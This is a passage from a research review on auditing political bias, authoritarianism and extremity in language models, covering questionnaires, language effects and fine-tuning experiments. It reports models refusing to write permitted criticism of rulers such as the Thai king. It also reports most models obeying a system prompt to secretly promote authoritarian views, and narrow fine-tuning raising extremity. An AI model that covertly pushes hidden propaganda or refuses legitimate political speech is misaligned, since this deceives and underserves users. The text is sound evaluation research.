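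The main measure is the percentage of authoritarian responses. On the closed questionnaires, models ranged from 18% to above 50%, while answering at random would give 44.7%. With open answers, the estimates ranged from 15.1% for YandexGPT 5 to 79.0% for GigaChat, both Russian models. Claude Haiku 4.5 was at 21.4% and Grok 4.1 Fast at 52.4%. These estimates are rough, and Grok's 95% interval extends from 34.4% to 100%. On the realistic requests, the rates were only about 1% to 8%.

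Einwiller and colleagues interpret the questionnaire results as substantial authoritarian agreement because a non-authoritarian respondent would score zero. That standard is too strict for some of the instruments. In one, dressing carefully or finishing what you start counts as a sign of authoritarian rigidity. Rokeach's scale includes a wish to do something of great benefit to the world, which a model trained to be helpful will presumably endorse. Another instrument includes the statement that National Socialism also had its good sides. A percentage that counts all these answers alike doesn't distinguish a model that is merely fussy from one that holds fascist views.

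Four of the 15 instruments also have no reversed statements, so a model could score 100% on those by agreeing with every statement. None of the 15 specifically measures left-wing authoritarianism. Rokeach's scale comes closest, since it covers intolerance on both sides. A model that supported confiscating the property of the rich by force could therefore answer most of the 15 questionnaires without standing out.

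The realistic requests avoid some of these problems because the judge checks the response itself for submission and aggression, whichever side the authority is on. Submission was the most common of the three. Einwiller and colleagues suggest that this may come from training models to be helpful assistants. The requests probably contribute too, since a policy statement about an absolute monarchy is likely to treat the monarch's authority as a given.

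A model's country of origin didn't predict its results. The three models that stood out were Grok from the United States, EuroLLM from the European Union and GigaChat from Russia. Only two of the models were Chinese, though, which is too few to conclude much about models from China.

An auditor would like to use the questionnaires as an easier substitute for the realistic requests. Einwiller and colleagues calculated how well a model's authoritarian rate on each questionnaire format, and on the vignettes, predicted its rate on realistic requests. They included 14 models and left out three that were intermediate stages of a model's training.

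| Approach | Correlation with realistic requests | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Closed questionnaires | 0.01 | −0.47 to 0.61 |
| Open answers | 0.65 | 0.02 to 0.91 |
| Vignettes | 0.56 | −0.05 to 0.86 |

Closed questionnaires, which most earlier work used, did not predict which models would write authoritarian text. Open answers predicted this moderately well. But with only 14 models, the intervals for the two correlations overlap so much that the true values could be similar. The result is a good reason not to rely on closed questionnaires, but it doesn't prove that they are worthless.

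Combining all three approaches didn't solve the problem. The combined prediction of a held-back model's realistic rate was typically wrong by 1.3 percentage points, a large error given that most of the realistic rates were only a few per cent. If the prediction was 2%, the actual rate might be anywhere from 0.7% to 3.3%, and would often fall outside that range.

The kind of authoritarianism the models showed also differed between approaches. Aggression was very rare in open answers to questionnaires but common in the vignettes. Einwiller and colleagues suggest that developers have trained models to avoid aggressive statements, and that this training doesn't carry over to unfamiliar situations in which the model has to choose an action. If so, a model could reject harsh punishment in principle and still recommend it in a particular case.

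Finally, the researchers gave each model a system prompt that told it to secretly promote authoritarian views. Fifteen of the 17 became more authoritarian, and most went from rejecting the questionnaire statements to agreeing with them. Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3 changed the most. The increase was also very large on the realistic requests. YandexGPT 5 did not change, and Claude Haiku 4.5 became slightly less authoritarian because it refused to cooperate. An operator wanting a propaganda bot could therefore have used almost any of these models, whatever its score under normal conditions.

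Users may accidentally cause a milder version of this. Researchers at the University of Miami and the Network Contagion Research Institute, which studies online extremism, reported in January 2026 that ChatGPT can pick up and magnify authoritarian ideas after seemingly harmless exchanges. *ChatGPT can embrace authoritarian ideas after just one prompt, researchers say* (2026) describes this as "resonance" with the user's views. It resembles Törnberg and Schimmel's finding that models tend to give the answer the asker seems to want. An auditor who starts a new conversation for every question wouldn't see this effect.

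### English and Mandarin

A model's score can also depend on the language of the question. *Democratic or Authoritarian?* (Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models in English and Mandarin. The models first rated 30 statements from the F-scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree).

In English, every model averaged below the midpoint of 3.5, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest score, 1.89. All the models scored higher in Mandarin, and the difference was statistically significant for four of them. Llama 4 Maverick reached 3.86 in Mandarin, just above the average of about 3.84 for Americans in the original research. Claude's score on the statement that young people need strict discipline and the will to fight for family and country rose from 2.67 in English to 4.00 in Mandarin.

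The researchers then asked the models 39 questions about the leader of each of 197 countries, such as whether they approved of the leader's handling of the economy. They converted the answers to a favourability score from −1 to +1, and used an academic database to classify each country as democratic or authoritarian. These are the averages of the published scores for the eight models:

| Language | Authoritarian leaders | Democratic leaders | Difference |
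|---|---|---|---|
| English | −0.07 | +0.11 | 0.17 |
| Mandarin | +0.10 | +0.21 | 0.11 |

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues emphasise that the models distinguish less between democratic and authoritarian leaders in Mandarin. That is true on average and for six of the eight models, but Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 distinguished slightly more. In the table, democratic leaders also got better ratings in Mandarin. The models seem generally more approving in Mandarin, as well as more lenient toward authoritarian leaders.

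A general tendency to agree would also raise the F-scale scores, because agreement with the original statements always counts as authoritarian. Adding reversed statements in both languages could test this. If a model also agreed more with the reversed statements in Mandarin, its higher score in that language would be partly due to this tendency.

There is separate evidence that language affects the content of a model's answers. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) describes a study in *Nature* in which researchers asked ChatGPT whether China is a democracy. In English, ChatGPT answered that China isn't generally considered one, but in Chinese it answered that this depends on the definition of democracy. The researchers attribute such differences to training text that governments have influenced, though they found no evidence that governments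 had deliberately targeted chatbots.

In their third test, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues asked language models for a role model from each of 222 nationalities, without mentioning politics. In English, 38.0% of the names were political figures, and a judge model classified 35.9% of those as authoritarian. In Mandarin, the figures were 45.3% and 42.0%. Authoritarian political figures therefore made up about 14% of all the role models in English and 19% in Mandarin. Fidel Castro and Bashar al-Assad were among them.

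This is the test closest to ordinary use, but a name alone is hard to interpret. The researchers suspect that the models often took "role model" to mean an important historical figure. For countries under authoritarian rule, 67.2% of the political role models were authoritarian, which may partly reflect how few democratic leaders those countries have had. When the researchers added a definition that stressed socially beneficial behaviour, the models named fewer authoritarian figures but still named some. Castro and Assad come from different political traditions, so a left-right score for these answers would be of little use.

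### Refusal to criticise rulers

A model can also favour authoritarian governments by declining to write criticism of them. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions about what people may post on its platforms, measures this in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). It asked ten models from six companies for protest flyers and satirical poems about governments and leaders in ten countries. The Board chose Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey because they enforce laws against criticising the authorities, as its *An Export We Don't Want* explains. The other five were Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States.

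On average, the models refused 34% of the requests about the restrictive countries and 14% of those about the permissive ones. The Board sent all the requests from Australia, where such criticism is legal. According to ABC News, Claude would write a pamphlet against Donald Trump or King Charles, but not against the king of Thailand, the Saudi crown prince or China's leader. Gemini 3 Pro declined to criticise the Thai king, saying this would violate Thailand's laws against insulting the monarchy. Refusal rates varied widely between models, and Fortune (2026) lists Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast among the least likely to refuse.

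The Board also asked the models for their opinions. The models refused about equally often for both groups of countries, but they were more likely to recommend supporting the permissive governments and to advise against protesting the restrictive ones. They usually advised against protesting because it was dangerous, and seldom because they favored the government.

Whether this counts as authoritarian submission depends on how much motive matters. The models did in effect comply with the wishes of governments that forbid criticism, and Altemeyer's definition includes compliance. But a person who warns a friend not to insult the Thai king isn't showing respect for the king. The models' explanations don't settle the question, because some models cited a general rule against criticising named leaders and then wrote the same kind of flyer about a leader in a permissive country. The Board doesn't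 identify a cause, but mentions training data, safety training and deliberate restrictions as possible ones. It also used few prompts, so the difference of 20 percentage points is stronger evidence of the general pattern than of any one model's behaviour.

Neither a left-right score nor an authoritarianism questionnaire would detect this behaviour. China's government is communist and Saudi Arabia's is a conservative monarchy, so a reluctance to criticise both is not clearly left or right. A refusal also leaves no political text for a judge model to rate. If an auditor discarded the refusals and scored only the finished flyers, a model that refused to criticise the Thai king could get the same score as one that agreed. The Board could see the difference because it made the same requests about both groups of countries and counted the refusals.

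## Political science instruments with more than one dimension

Besides authoritarianism questionnaires, political scientists have other alternatives to a left-right score, including scales that place voters on economic and social issues separately, expert ratings of political parties, and questionnaires about populism. An auditor could use any of these. But researchers designed them for people and parties, and the same answer may mean something different when it comes from a language model.

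### Economic and social scales for voters

In 2009 the political scientists Shawn Treier and Sunshine Hillygus applied item response theory to Americans' views on policy, in *The nature of political ideology in the contemporary electorate*. A two-dimensional version of the logistic model gives each respondent two positions instead of one:

$$P(\text{agree}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a_1\theta_1 + a_2\theta_2 - b)}}$$

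Here $\theta_1$ is the respondent's economic position and $\theta_2$ is their social position. A question about the minimum wage would have a large $a_1$ and an $a_2$ near zero, and a question about abortion would have the reverse.

Treier and Hillygus found that a single dimension organises political rhetoric in the United States but not the beliefs of the public. Many voters were liberal on one dimension and conservative on another. When asked to place themselves on a single liberal-conservative scale, these voters tended to choose "moderate" or "don't know". An auditor should therefore be wary of asking a model to place itself on such a scale, because even people with strong views often give the same answer as centrists.

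Feldman and Johnston (2014), in *Understanding the determinants of political ideology*, argue that describing Americans' views on domestic policy requires at least two dimensions. They also found that different traits predict each dimension. Religious people, for example, are much more likely to be socially conservative but not much more likely to be economically conservative. If the two dimensions were one, the same traits should predict both.

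According to *A multidimensional study of ideological preferences and priorities* (2014), the vast majority of Americans care more about economic issues than social ones, and this affects both where they place themselves on a single ideological scale and how they vote.

The evidence for these scales is that they fit people's answers and help predict their votes. A language model doesn't vote, so an auditor would need to check its scores against some other behaviour, such as what it writes when nobody asks for its opinion. The scales would separate a model's economic positions from its social ones, but they mostly cover issues that divide ordinary voters, so they could still miss a model whose outputs support cancelling elections.

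### Expert ratings of parties

The Chapel Hill Expert Survey asks political scientists to rate European parties every few years. They score each party from 0 to 10 on a general left-right scale, an economic left-right scale and the GAL-TAN scale, which runs from green, alternative and libertarian (0) to traditional, authoritarian and nationalist (10). The survey's organisers check how closely the experts agree, and researchers have compared the ratings with party manifestos and surveys of voters and members of parliament.

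Poland's Law and Justice party shows what the extra axis adds. Experts rate it left of centre on the economy, because it expanded welfare payments, but close to the traditional end of GAL-TAN. Auditors using both axes could recognise a model that wrote like this party. On a general left-right scale, the model's welfare positions would either move its score toward the centre or be masked by its social views.

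GAL-TAN combines several positions that usually occur together in European parties but need not in a model. The Chapel Hill survey's question contrasts personal freedoms, such as abortion rights and same-sex marriage, with order, tradition and the government's moral authority. A party that supports legal abortion but wants to ban its rivals has no obvious place on this scale. The Political Compass's social axis has the same weakness, although the Chapel Hill survey is far better documented.

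V-Party, a database from the V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg, comes closer to measuring the rejection of democracy directly. Its anti-pluralism index draws on expert answers to four questions about a party:

- whether its leaders demonise their opponents
- whether it is committed to free elections and free speech
- whether it supports minority rights
- whether it discourages violence against opponents

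None of these questions depends on economic policy, so a communist party and a fascist party can both score high. A statistical model adjusts for some experts being stricter than others. Anna Lührmann, Juraj Medzihorsky and Staffan Lindberg designed the index and tested its predictive power. *Walking the Talk* (2021) reports that parties with high scores before taking office were more likely to damage democracy once in power. This is stronger evidence than most political questionnaires have.

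The index wouldn't detect an extreme economic policy or closed-minded certainty. It also describes a whole party around the time of an election, so it offers no guidance on how to treat a model that gives democratic answers 99 times and calls for a coup once. Because it combines four questions into one number, a party can score very badly on one and still get a moderate total.

### Populist attitudes

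Most researchers who study populism treat it as a "thin" ideology that divides society into a virtuous people and a corrupt elite and can accompany either left-wing or right-wing policies. *Measuring populism in Europe* describes populism in individuals as resentment of established political elites and a demand for direct involvement in decisions. A populism scale could therefore detect a change in how a model talks about politicians even if its views on tax and immigration stayed the same.

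There are several rival scales. Wuttke, Schimpf and Schoen (2020), in *When the Whole Is Greater than the Sum of Its Parts*, compare five of them, mainly three that each divide populism into three parts. One, adapted for a German election survey, has three statements for each part:

| Part | Example, paraphrased |
|---|---|
| Anti-elitism | Politicians talk a lot and do little |
| A homogeneous people | Ordinary people have the same values and interests |
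| Popular sovereignty | The people should decide the most important issues by referendum |

Other scales replace one of the parts with a "Manichean outlook", the view that politics is a struggle between good and evil. Van Hauwaert et al. (2018), in *Public opinion surveys*, criticize researchers for using different statements in different combinations and for often assuming, without testing, that a scale works equally well in every country. Van Hauwaert, Schimpf and Azevedo (2020), in *The measurement of populist attitudes*, applied item response theory to six established statements and two new ones across several countries. This kind of analysis can show at which levels of populism a statement is informative. That matters to an auditor because a scale may separate mild populists from everyone else without separating extreme populists from mild ones. The statement about politicians who talk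 a lot and do little would probably fail in this way, since many people with no extreme views agree with it.

Populism scales also miss any extremism that favours an elite. Someone who wants the army to govern and ordinary people to obey would get a low score.

### When one part must not make up for another

Most studies average the parts of a populism scale. Wuttke and colleagues object that this contradicts the definition of populism, which requires all the parts at once. They call such a concept *non-compensatory*, because a high value on one part can't make up for a low value on another. Likewise, a country with rigged elections isn't even partly a liberal democracy, however well it protects minority rights.

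They compare three rules for combining the parts $c_1, \dots, c_n$. The first is the mean, the second is the minimum,

$$\text{score} = \min(c_1, \dots, c_n)$$

and the third counts a person as a populist only if every part is above a set threshold. Suppose that three people answer on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Person | Anti-elitism | Homogeneous people | Popular sovereignty | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
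| A | 5 | 1 | 5 | 3.67 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.67 | 3 |
| C | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4.67 | 4 |

Person A despises politicians and wants more referendums, but thinks ordinary people disagree about almost everything. Person B is moderately populist in every respect. A and B have the same mean score, but B's minimum is well above A's. With a threshold of 3.5 on every part, only C counts as a populist. Wuttke and colleagues also mention compromises such as the geometric mean, which is 2.9 for A and 3.6 for B. The geometric mean suits a concept in which a high score on one part can partly make up for a low score on another.

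In real surveys, it matters a good deal whether a respondent's score is the mean of the parts or the minimum. The two scores correlated at 0.89 among 13,563 Germans. With a different scale in nine other countries, the correlation ranged from 0.39 in France to 0.63 in the United States, although both scores came from the same answers. The two scores differ most when the parts are only weakly related.

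The threshold rule shows this even more clearly. Wuttke and colleagues set the bar for each part at the level that only the top quarter of respondents exceeded. If the three parts were unrelated, the share above all three bars would be

$$0.25^3 = 1.6\%$$

and if they were perfectly related, it would be 25%. The actual figure was about 5% in Germany. On the scale with weakly related parts it was 0.6% in the United States, or about three people in a sample of 505.

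Averaging can also produce misleading explanations. In the nine countries, people with high average populism scores had less trust in parties, parliaments and governments, but of the three parts, only anti-elitism was consistently linked to distrust. An auditor could make the same mistake by reporting that a model had become more populist when it had only become more critical of politicians.

The minimum score is right for checking whether a model has all the parts of something, but an alarm should use the maximum, because any one part could be a problem by itself. Suppose a model scores 5 out of 5 for endorsing violence, 1 for anti-pluralism and 1 for authoritarian submission. Its mean is 2.33 and its minimum is 1, so only the maximum, 5, shows a problem serious enough to block its release.

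An evaluation can combine the two rules by taking the minimum within each concept and the maximum across concepts. If Person A were a model that also scored 4 for endorsing violence and 2 for anti-pluralism, its populism score would be 1 and its alarm score would be 4.

Both rules are more sensitive to measurement error than a mean is. Suppose a model's true score is 2 on every scale and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The expected mean is 2, but the expected maximum is 2.42 with three scales and 2.77 with ten, because the maximum picks out the score with the largest upward error. Asking more questions on each scale reduces the error. The scales also need comparable units, or the scale that is hardest to agree with will determine the minimum. Wuttke and colleagues dealt with this by standardising the answers first.

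### Web tests with several axes

Model auditors have mostly used free web tests instead of these instruments. Besides the Political Compass, two popular tests are 8values, which has 70 statements and four axes (economic, diplomatic, civil and societal), and SapplyValues, which has 46 statements and three axes (economic, authority and progressivism). Their makers publish the scoring code but offer nothing comparable to the Chapel Hill survey's cross-checks or V-Party's test against what parties did in office.

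Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave all three tests to 26 models, ten times each. They call the tests standardised psychometric instruments and keep the original wording of every statement to preserve the tests' validity. This precaution is strange because nobody has documented that the tests are valid.

The economic axes of the three tests agreed closely, with correlations above 0.9. The axes for authority did not. On the Political Compass, 25 of the 26 models were on the libertarian side. On SapplyValues, going by the published averages, 21 of the same 26 were on the authoritarian side, though mostly by a small margin. Two of the models illustrate the problem:

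| Axis | GPT-4.1 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Political Compass, social (positive = authoritarian) | −5.43 | −5.81 |
| SapplyValues, authority (positive = authoritarian) | +2.13 | −4.43 |
| 8values, liberty (0 to 100) | 63.1 | 67.8 |

An auditor using only the Political Compass would consider the two models equally libertarian, while one using only SapplyValues would put them on opposite sides.

Sakhawat and colleagues conclude that the Compass's social axis measures cultural progressivism instead of authority, because it correlated at 0.72 with progressivism on SapplyValues and at 0.03 with authority. This fits the mixture of questions on that axis, but their data could also mean that the SapplyValues authority axis is the outlier. The Compass axis also correlated at 0.74 with the liberty axis of 8values, and the supposed measures of authority on 8values and SapplyValues were slightly negatively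 correlated with each other (−0.19).

The sample is also small. The 0.72 correlation appears to come from seven models, each tested with ten wordings. Across the 26 models the correlation was 0.64, and eight of those models came from OpenAI, so they are hardly independent.

Changes within a model also fit the progressivism explanation poorly. Sakhawat and colleagues compared two Llama 3 models before and after instruction tuning. Both became more progressive on SapplyValues, the larger one by 5.93 points, but moved toward the authoritarian end of the Compass's social axis, by 3.29 and 1.59 points. If that axis measured progressivism, both should have moved toward its libertarian end.

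More axes didn't reliably reveal more structure among the models. The paper reports that 8values separates groups of models more clearly than the Compass, but this is true only when the models are divided into two groups. The Compass did better for every larger number of groups the researchers tried.

### Far-left and far-right news

The same study tested whether a model's political position affects its work. The 26 models rated 1,063 news articles from −3 (far left) to +3 (far right). The researchers compared these ratings with labels from Ground News, a website that combines assessments from three media-monitoring organisations.

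| Label | Ratings | Correct | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far left | 78 | 19.2% | 1.31 |
| Centre | 9,182 | 47.6% | 0.69 |
| Far right | 728 | 2.1% | 1.88 |

The models almost never recognised a far-right article as far right. Ratings stop at +3, so every error on these articles is toward the centre, and an average error of 1.88 means an average rating of about +1.1, which is close to the rating for an article that only leans right. Far-left articles averaged about −1.7, which is closest to plain "left". This matters for any audit that relies on a judge model to notice extreme content.

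The contrast between far left and far right is much less reliable than it looks. The 78 far-left ratings came from 26 models, so they cover only three articles, compared with 28 on the far right. Ground News also labels outlets rather than articles, so if a far-right website publishes an ordinary report about a flood, the "correct" answer is still far right. A model that sees only the headline and first paragraph can't be expected to know that.

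Sakhawat and colleagues then checked whether a model's position on the tests predicted its errors, and found no statistically significant relationship. A model's economic score had almost no relationship with its errors on right-leaning articles ($p = 0.86$). The result closest to significance linked progressivism to the gap in errors between far-right and far-left articles ($p = 0.07$). The more progressive models did relatively better on far-right articles, which is the opposite of what one might suspect.

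This is weak evidence that no link exists. With 26 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.39 to be statistically significant, and the correlation for progressivism was about 0.37. Nearly all the models were also in the same political quadrant, which makes any relationship harder to detect. The far-left half of that comparison rests on the same three articles. An auditor can safely conclude from the study that nobody has yet shown that these test scores predict how a model will treat political text.

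### Whether human dimensions hold in models

A better questionnaire might solve some of these problems. Faulborn and colleagues turned to the World Values Survey for this reason, and scored economic and cultural issues separately. They had GPT-4 write a reworded version and a reversed version of each statement, then combined these and the original with ten introductions, giving 30 ways to ask each question.

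The scores were often unstable across these versions. In a later study, Sakhawat and colleagues found that wording explained less than 2% of the variation in scores. But their wordings differed only trivially ("What is your opinion on..." and "What is your view on...") and the models always had to choose from a fixed list, so the two results are compatible.

Scoring can lose information even when the survey items are good. The World Values Survey includes a statement in favor of a strong leader who can ignore parliament and elections. Faulborn and colleagues labelled every statement as left or right, and as economic or cultural, so agreement with this one has to count as either left or right. A model whose outputs favor a left-wing strongman would get the same points on this item as one whose outputs favor a right-wing strongman.

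A scale adds up answers to several questions because people's answers to them tend to go together. Researchers check this with factor analysis, which tests whether the answers group together as the theory predicts. This pattern may not hold in language models. Einwiller and colleagues found that the expected factors were a poor fit for models' answers to authoritarianism questionnaires. Without the pattern, the total no longer represents one underlying attitude.

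### The language of the test

Psychologists call an instrument *invariant* if people with the same attitude get the same expected score whichever group they belong to or language they use. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested whether conclusions drawn from the Political Compass survive a change of language. They gave the official English, Spanish and French versions to five models, four times each. These are the economic scores:

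| Model | English | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −5.65 | −3.53 | −0.87 |
| GPT-4o | −5.68 | −5.75 | −6.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | −5.71 | −5.81 | −7.43 |
| Qwen-2.5 | −6.28 | −6.28 | −5.96 |
| Mistral Large | −4.87 | −6.59 | −6.18 |

Mistral Large is the least left-wing of the five models in English and the most left-wing in Spanish. Depending on the language and axis, four or five of the ten pairs of models swapped order when the test was not in English. Some of these swaps mean little, since the three GPT models are within 0.06 points of each other in English. But the models did not shift in a common direction that an auditor could correct for. In French, GPT-3.5 moved far to the right while GPT-5.2 moved left.

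The official translations might have caused the shifts, so the researchers retranslated the questionnaire with DeepL, a translation program. Thirteen of the original shifts had been too large to depend on a few questions, and twelve of those remained. Rewording had a bigger effect. When the researchers translated the English questionnaire into German and back, the economic scores of four models moved between 0.9 and 2.5 points to the right, even though the test was still in English. The reworded questions also eliminated GPT-3.5's shift to the right in Spanish. Scores on another web test, from IDRlabs, also varied with language, but not in the same way.

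A 2026 study by Weeber and colleagues, cited by Levy Yeyati and colleagues, found much smaller differences, very few of them significant, using 239 statements from voting-advice websites in five Western European languages. This may be partly because the study kept only the six of fifteen models that answered consistently enough. Its statements also concern concrete policies and are probably easier to translate than the Compass's slogans.

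*Navigating the digital spectrum* also finds language effects and attributes them to translation, uneven knowledge of political concepts across languages, and safety training that works mainly in English. It advises against treating them as a sign that models adapt to each country's politics. The economic axis is especially unstable because it is based on only 18 questions.

### For and against human scales

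In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023), Tom Sühr and colleagues found that models often agreed with opposite statements, such as that they are introverted and that they are extraverted, and that the answers did not form the five personality factors found in people. Their 2025 paper, *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, argues that a test score has meaning only for the population on which researchers calibrated the test. A score of 4 on a populism scale is informative about a person because thousands of other people have taken the test, and researchers know what else people who score 4 tend to believe and do. Nobody yet knows what the same score implies about a model's other answers and behavior.

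The political evidence mostly supports them. Closed-ended authoritarianism questionnaires didn't predict what models wrote in response to realistic requests, and the web tests didn't detectably predict how models rated the news. Törnberg and Schimmel also found that models' answers shifted when the questioner's politics changed, which is hard to explain if the answers reflect a fixed trait.

Scales designed for people are still useful because auditors usually want to compare models with people. A newly invented test could rank fifty models without showing whether any of them is further from the public than an ordinary politician is. Human scales also draw on decades of thought about what a concept includes. An auditor who starts from nothing will probably overlook something, as the makers of left-right scales overlooked anti-pluralism.

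An auditor can also use the questions without claiming that the answers measure traits. If a model writes that a strong leader should ignore elections, users may read that answer, whether or not it reflects a stable attitude. But the auditor can't assume that the answer predicts the model's views on censorship or violence, and has to ask about those separately.

The expert surveys avoid part of the problem because experts rate what a party says and does in public, not what it privately believes. An auditor could likewise have raters apply V-Party's four questions to a model's responses. If the rater is a judge model, someone first has to check its ratings against those of human experts, and the far-right news articles are a reason to think the two might disagree.

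## What the scores show after fine-tuning

An auditor can avoid some of the problems of comparing models with people by comparing a model with an earlier version of itself. Econ-Right-Assistant, which looked almost exactly central after training on free-market economics, came from an experiment that made this comparison. Graham and colleagues trained more than twenty versions of GPT-4.1 on small, narrow datasets and tested them on subjects absent from the training. They gave several of these models both left-right tests and extremity tests, so we can check when the results conflict.

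### The training data and the shift formula

Each dataset had between 50 and 200 questions with answers. For the economics models, Claude Opus 4 answered 200 technical questions from a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced perspective, all in dry academic prose. On the best tax base, for example, the right-leaning answer was that taxes on capital discourage investment, and the left-leaning answer was to tax capital because its ownership is so concentrated at the top. Every dataset passed OpenAI's moderation check, and GPT-4.1 was trained only on the questions and answers, not the instructions to Claude.

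The resulting models are Econ-Right, Econ-Left and Econ-Balanced. Another model, Music-Right, was trained on 100 short answers expressing a taste for country music over hip-hop, with no political content.

To measure the effect on a prompt $p$, a judge model scores several responses from 0 (right) to 1 (left), and the researchers subtract the reference model's average from the fine-tuned model's:

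$$\Delta(p) = \bar{s}_{\text{fine-tuned}}(p) - \bar{s}_{\text{reference}}(p)$$

Training on economics changed how the models wrote about politics and culture. On criminal justice, for example, the reference model averaged about 0.65 and Econ-Right about 0.33, a shift of −0.32. Over ten such categories, including medicine, the environment and cultural taste, the average shift was −0.20 for Econ-Right, +0.20 for Econ-Left and −0.05 for Econ-Balanced. On control questions about hobbies and games, Econ-Right shifted by only −0.02.

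Graham and colleagues also tested whether the examples would have the same effect without training. They used *few-shot prompting*, putting five of the training answers into the reference model's system prompt and telling it to continue with the same perspective and values on all topics. The averages for other topics are calculated here from the published category scores.

| Model | Shift on economics | Average shift on ten other topics |
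|---|---|---|
| Econ-Right | −0.26 | −0.20 |
| Reference model with five right-leaning examples | −0.21 | −0.01 |
| Econ-Left | +0.24 | +0.20 |
| Reference model with five left-leaning examples | +0.17 | +0.15 |

The researchers recommend few-shot prompting as a quick way to preview which direction fine-tuning will push a model. It worked well for the left-leaning data. For the right-leaning data, it showed almost none of the shift on topics other than economics. On criminal justice, where Econ-Right moved furthest to the right, the five examples moved the reference model slightly to the left. A company that tested this dataset with a prompt before training could easily have concluded that it affected only economics.

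### A more neutral score and more extreme answers

Besides the 85 hard-right prompts, the extremity tests include 85 on hard-left themes, such as revolutionary violence and the denial of atrocities committed by communist governments. Each model answered every prompt three times, and GPT-4.1 judged the responses.

| Model | OpinionQA lean | Compass, economic | Compass, social | Hard-right extremity | Hard-left extremity |
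|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | +0.047 | −8.38 | −8.10 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Econ-Right | +0.008 | −4.00 | −6.62 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Econ-Balanced | +0.034 | −3.50 | −5.74 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Econ-Left | +0.072 | −10.00 | −9.49 | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| Music-Right | −0.058 | +3.38 | +6.10 | 0.65 | 0.30 |

Econ-Right's OpinionQA lean fell from +0.047 to +0.008 because its closeness to Republicans rose from 0.662 to 0.703 while its closeness to Democrats stayed at 0.71. Its closeness to the public as a whole also rose, from 0.688 to 0.708. An auditor checking for neutrality would count these changes as improvements. On the Political Compass, Econ-Right moved toward the centre on both axes but stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant.

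Over the same training, Econ-Right's hard-right extremity score rose from 0.09 to 0.28 and its hard-left score from 0.11 to 0.31, so its resistance to both kinds of prompts fell. The left-right scores do not show this. If the model had only moved to the right, one would expect it to resist hard-left prompts at least as firmly as before.

The survey questions didn't reveal the problem even on race, the most relevant subject. On the Pew questions about race in America, the partisan lean was +0.01 for Econ-Right, 0.00 for Econ-Left and −0.01 for Music-Right. But on a test that includes race science, Music-Right's hard-right extremity score was almost four times Econ-Left's.

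Some of Econ-Right's apparent moderation may also come from inconsistent answers. The researchers gave the models 159 questions, each with a left-wing and a right-wing answer, and presented the answers in both orders. Econ-Right picked the left-wing answer 62% of the time when it came first and 23% when it came second, which averages to 42% and looks moderate. Its usual choice changed with the order on 40% of the questions, compared with 18% for the reference model. The compass scores are also averages over two orders, so sensitivity to order could have pulled them toward the centre.

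### What a rise in the extremity score means

The judge rates how strongly a response resists extreme content, and the researchers subtract that rating from 1. The scoring guide for the hard-right prompts works out as follows:

| Extremity score | Response |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | Pushes back and explains why the premise is harmful |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | Declines the premise with a brief explanation |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | Is neutral or evasive, or refuses without explanation |
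| 0.6 to 0.8 | Partly goes along with the extreme view |
| 0.8 to 1 | Fully expresses or endorses it |

A bare refusal scores about 0.5, so a model's average can rise even if it endorses no extreme views. If a model used to explain at length why a premise was hateful and now declines it in one sentence, its score might rise from 0.1 to 0.3. The average is therefore a doubtful measure for models that have learned to write in a terse academic style.

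Two of the other models help separate style from content. Food-Scientist, which was fine-tuned on accurate, technical answers about food safety, scored 0.15 on both tests, so fine-tuning on dry text adds little by itself. But Econ-Balanced scored 0.28 on the hard-right prompts, the same as Econ-Right, so the right-wing slant of the training data added nothing in this comparison.

In other comparisons, the right-leaning models did score higher than the balanced ones. Among models trained in a friendly assistant tone, the right-leaning one scored 0.29 and the balanced one 0.22. Among models trained on practical business advice, the scores were 0.39 and 0.22. When the researchers ran the hard-right test again with five responses per prompt, Econ-Right scored 0.40, Econ-Balanced 0.29 and the reference model 0.14. The slant probably matters, but the size of its effect is uncertain, because Econ-Right's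 first score of 0.28 is well below the second run's 95% interval of 0.34 to 0.45.

In the second run, the judge also rated the political lean of the responses, this time from 0 (left) to 1 (right). A caption in the paper reverses this scale, but the judge's instructions are clear. Music-Classical, a model trained on a music professor's snobbish answers about taste, had a lean of 0.50, the midpoint, but its extremity score was 0.28, twice the reference model's. Here both scores describe the same responses, so different questions can't explain why only the extremity score stands out.

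GPT-4.1 was the only judge of extremity. Graham and colleagues repeated only the left-right scoring with models from other companies. The prompts were also leading, so the scores reflect how a model behaves under provocation and can't be used to estimate how often an ordinary user would see an extreme answer. A few examples needed little provocation, however. When asked for its opinion of Black people, Econ-Right attributed the remaining inequalities mainly to differences in skills and preferences and played down discrimination.

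### Think-tank data and false food-safety advice

The tail rate counts only responses that score above a threshold, so it avoids much of the problem with brief refusals. Graham and colleagues set the threshold at 0.7, the middle of the range for responses that partly go along with an extreme view. They report the tail rate for two models trained on human-written text, using answers copied word for word from think tanks. ThinkTank-Right was trained on 147 questions and answers published by the Tax Foundation, the Heritage Foundation and the Cato Institute, and ThinkTank-Left on 92 published by the Economic Policy Institute and the Center for American Progress.

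| Model | Average left-right shift | Tail rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | – | 0.4% |
| ThinkTank-Right | −0.07 | 24.7% |
| ThinkTank-Left | +0.11 | 5.1% |

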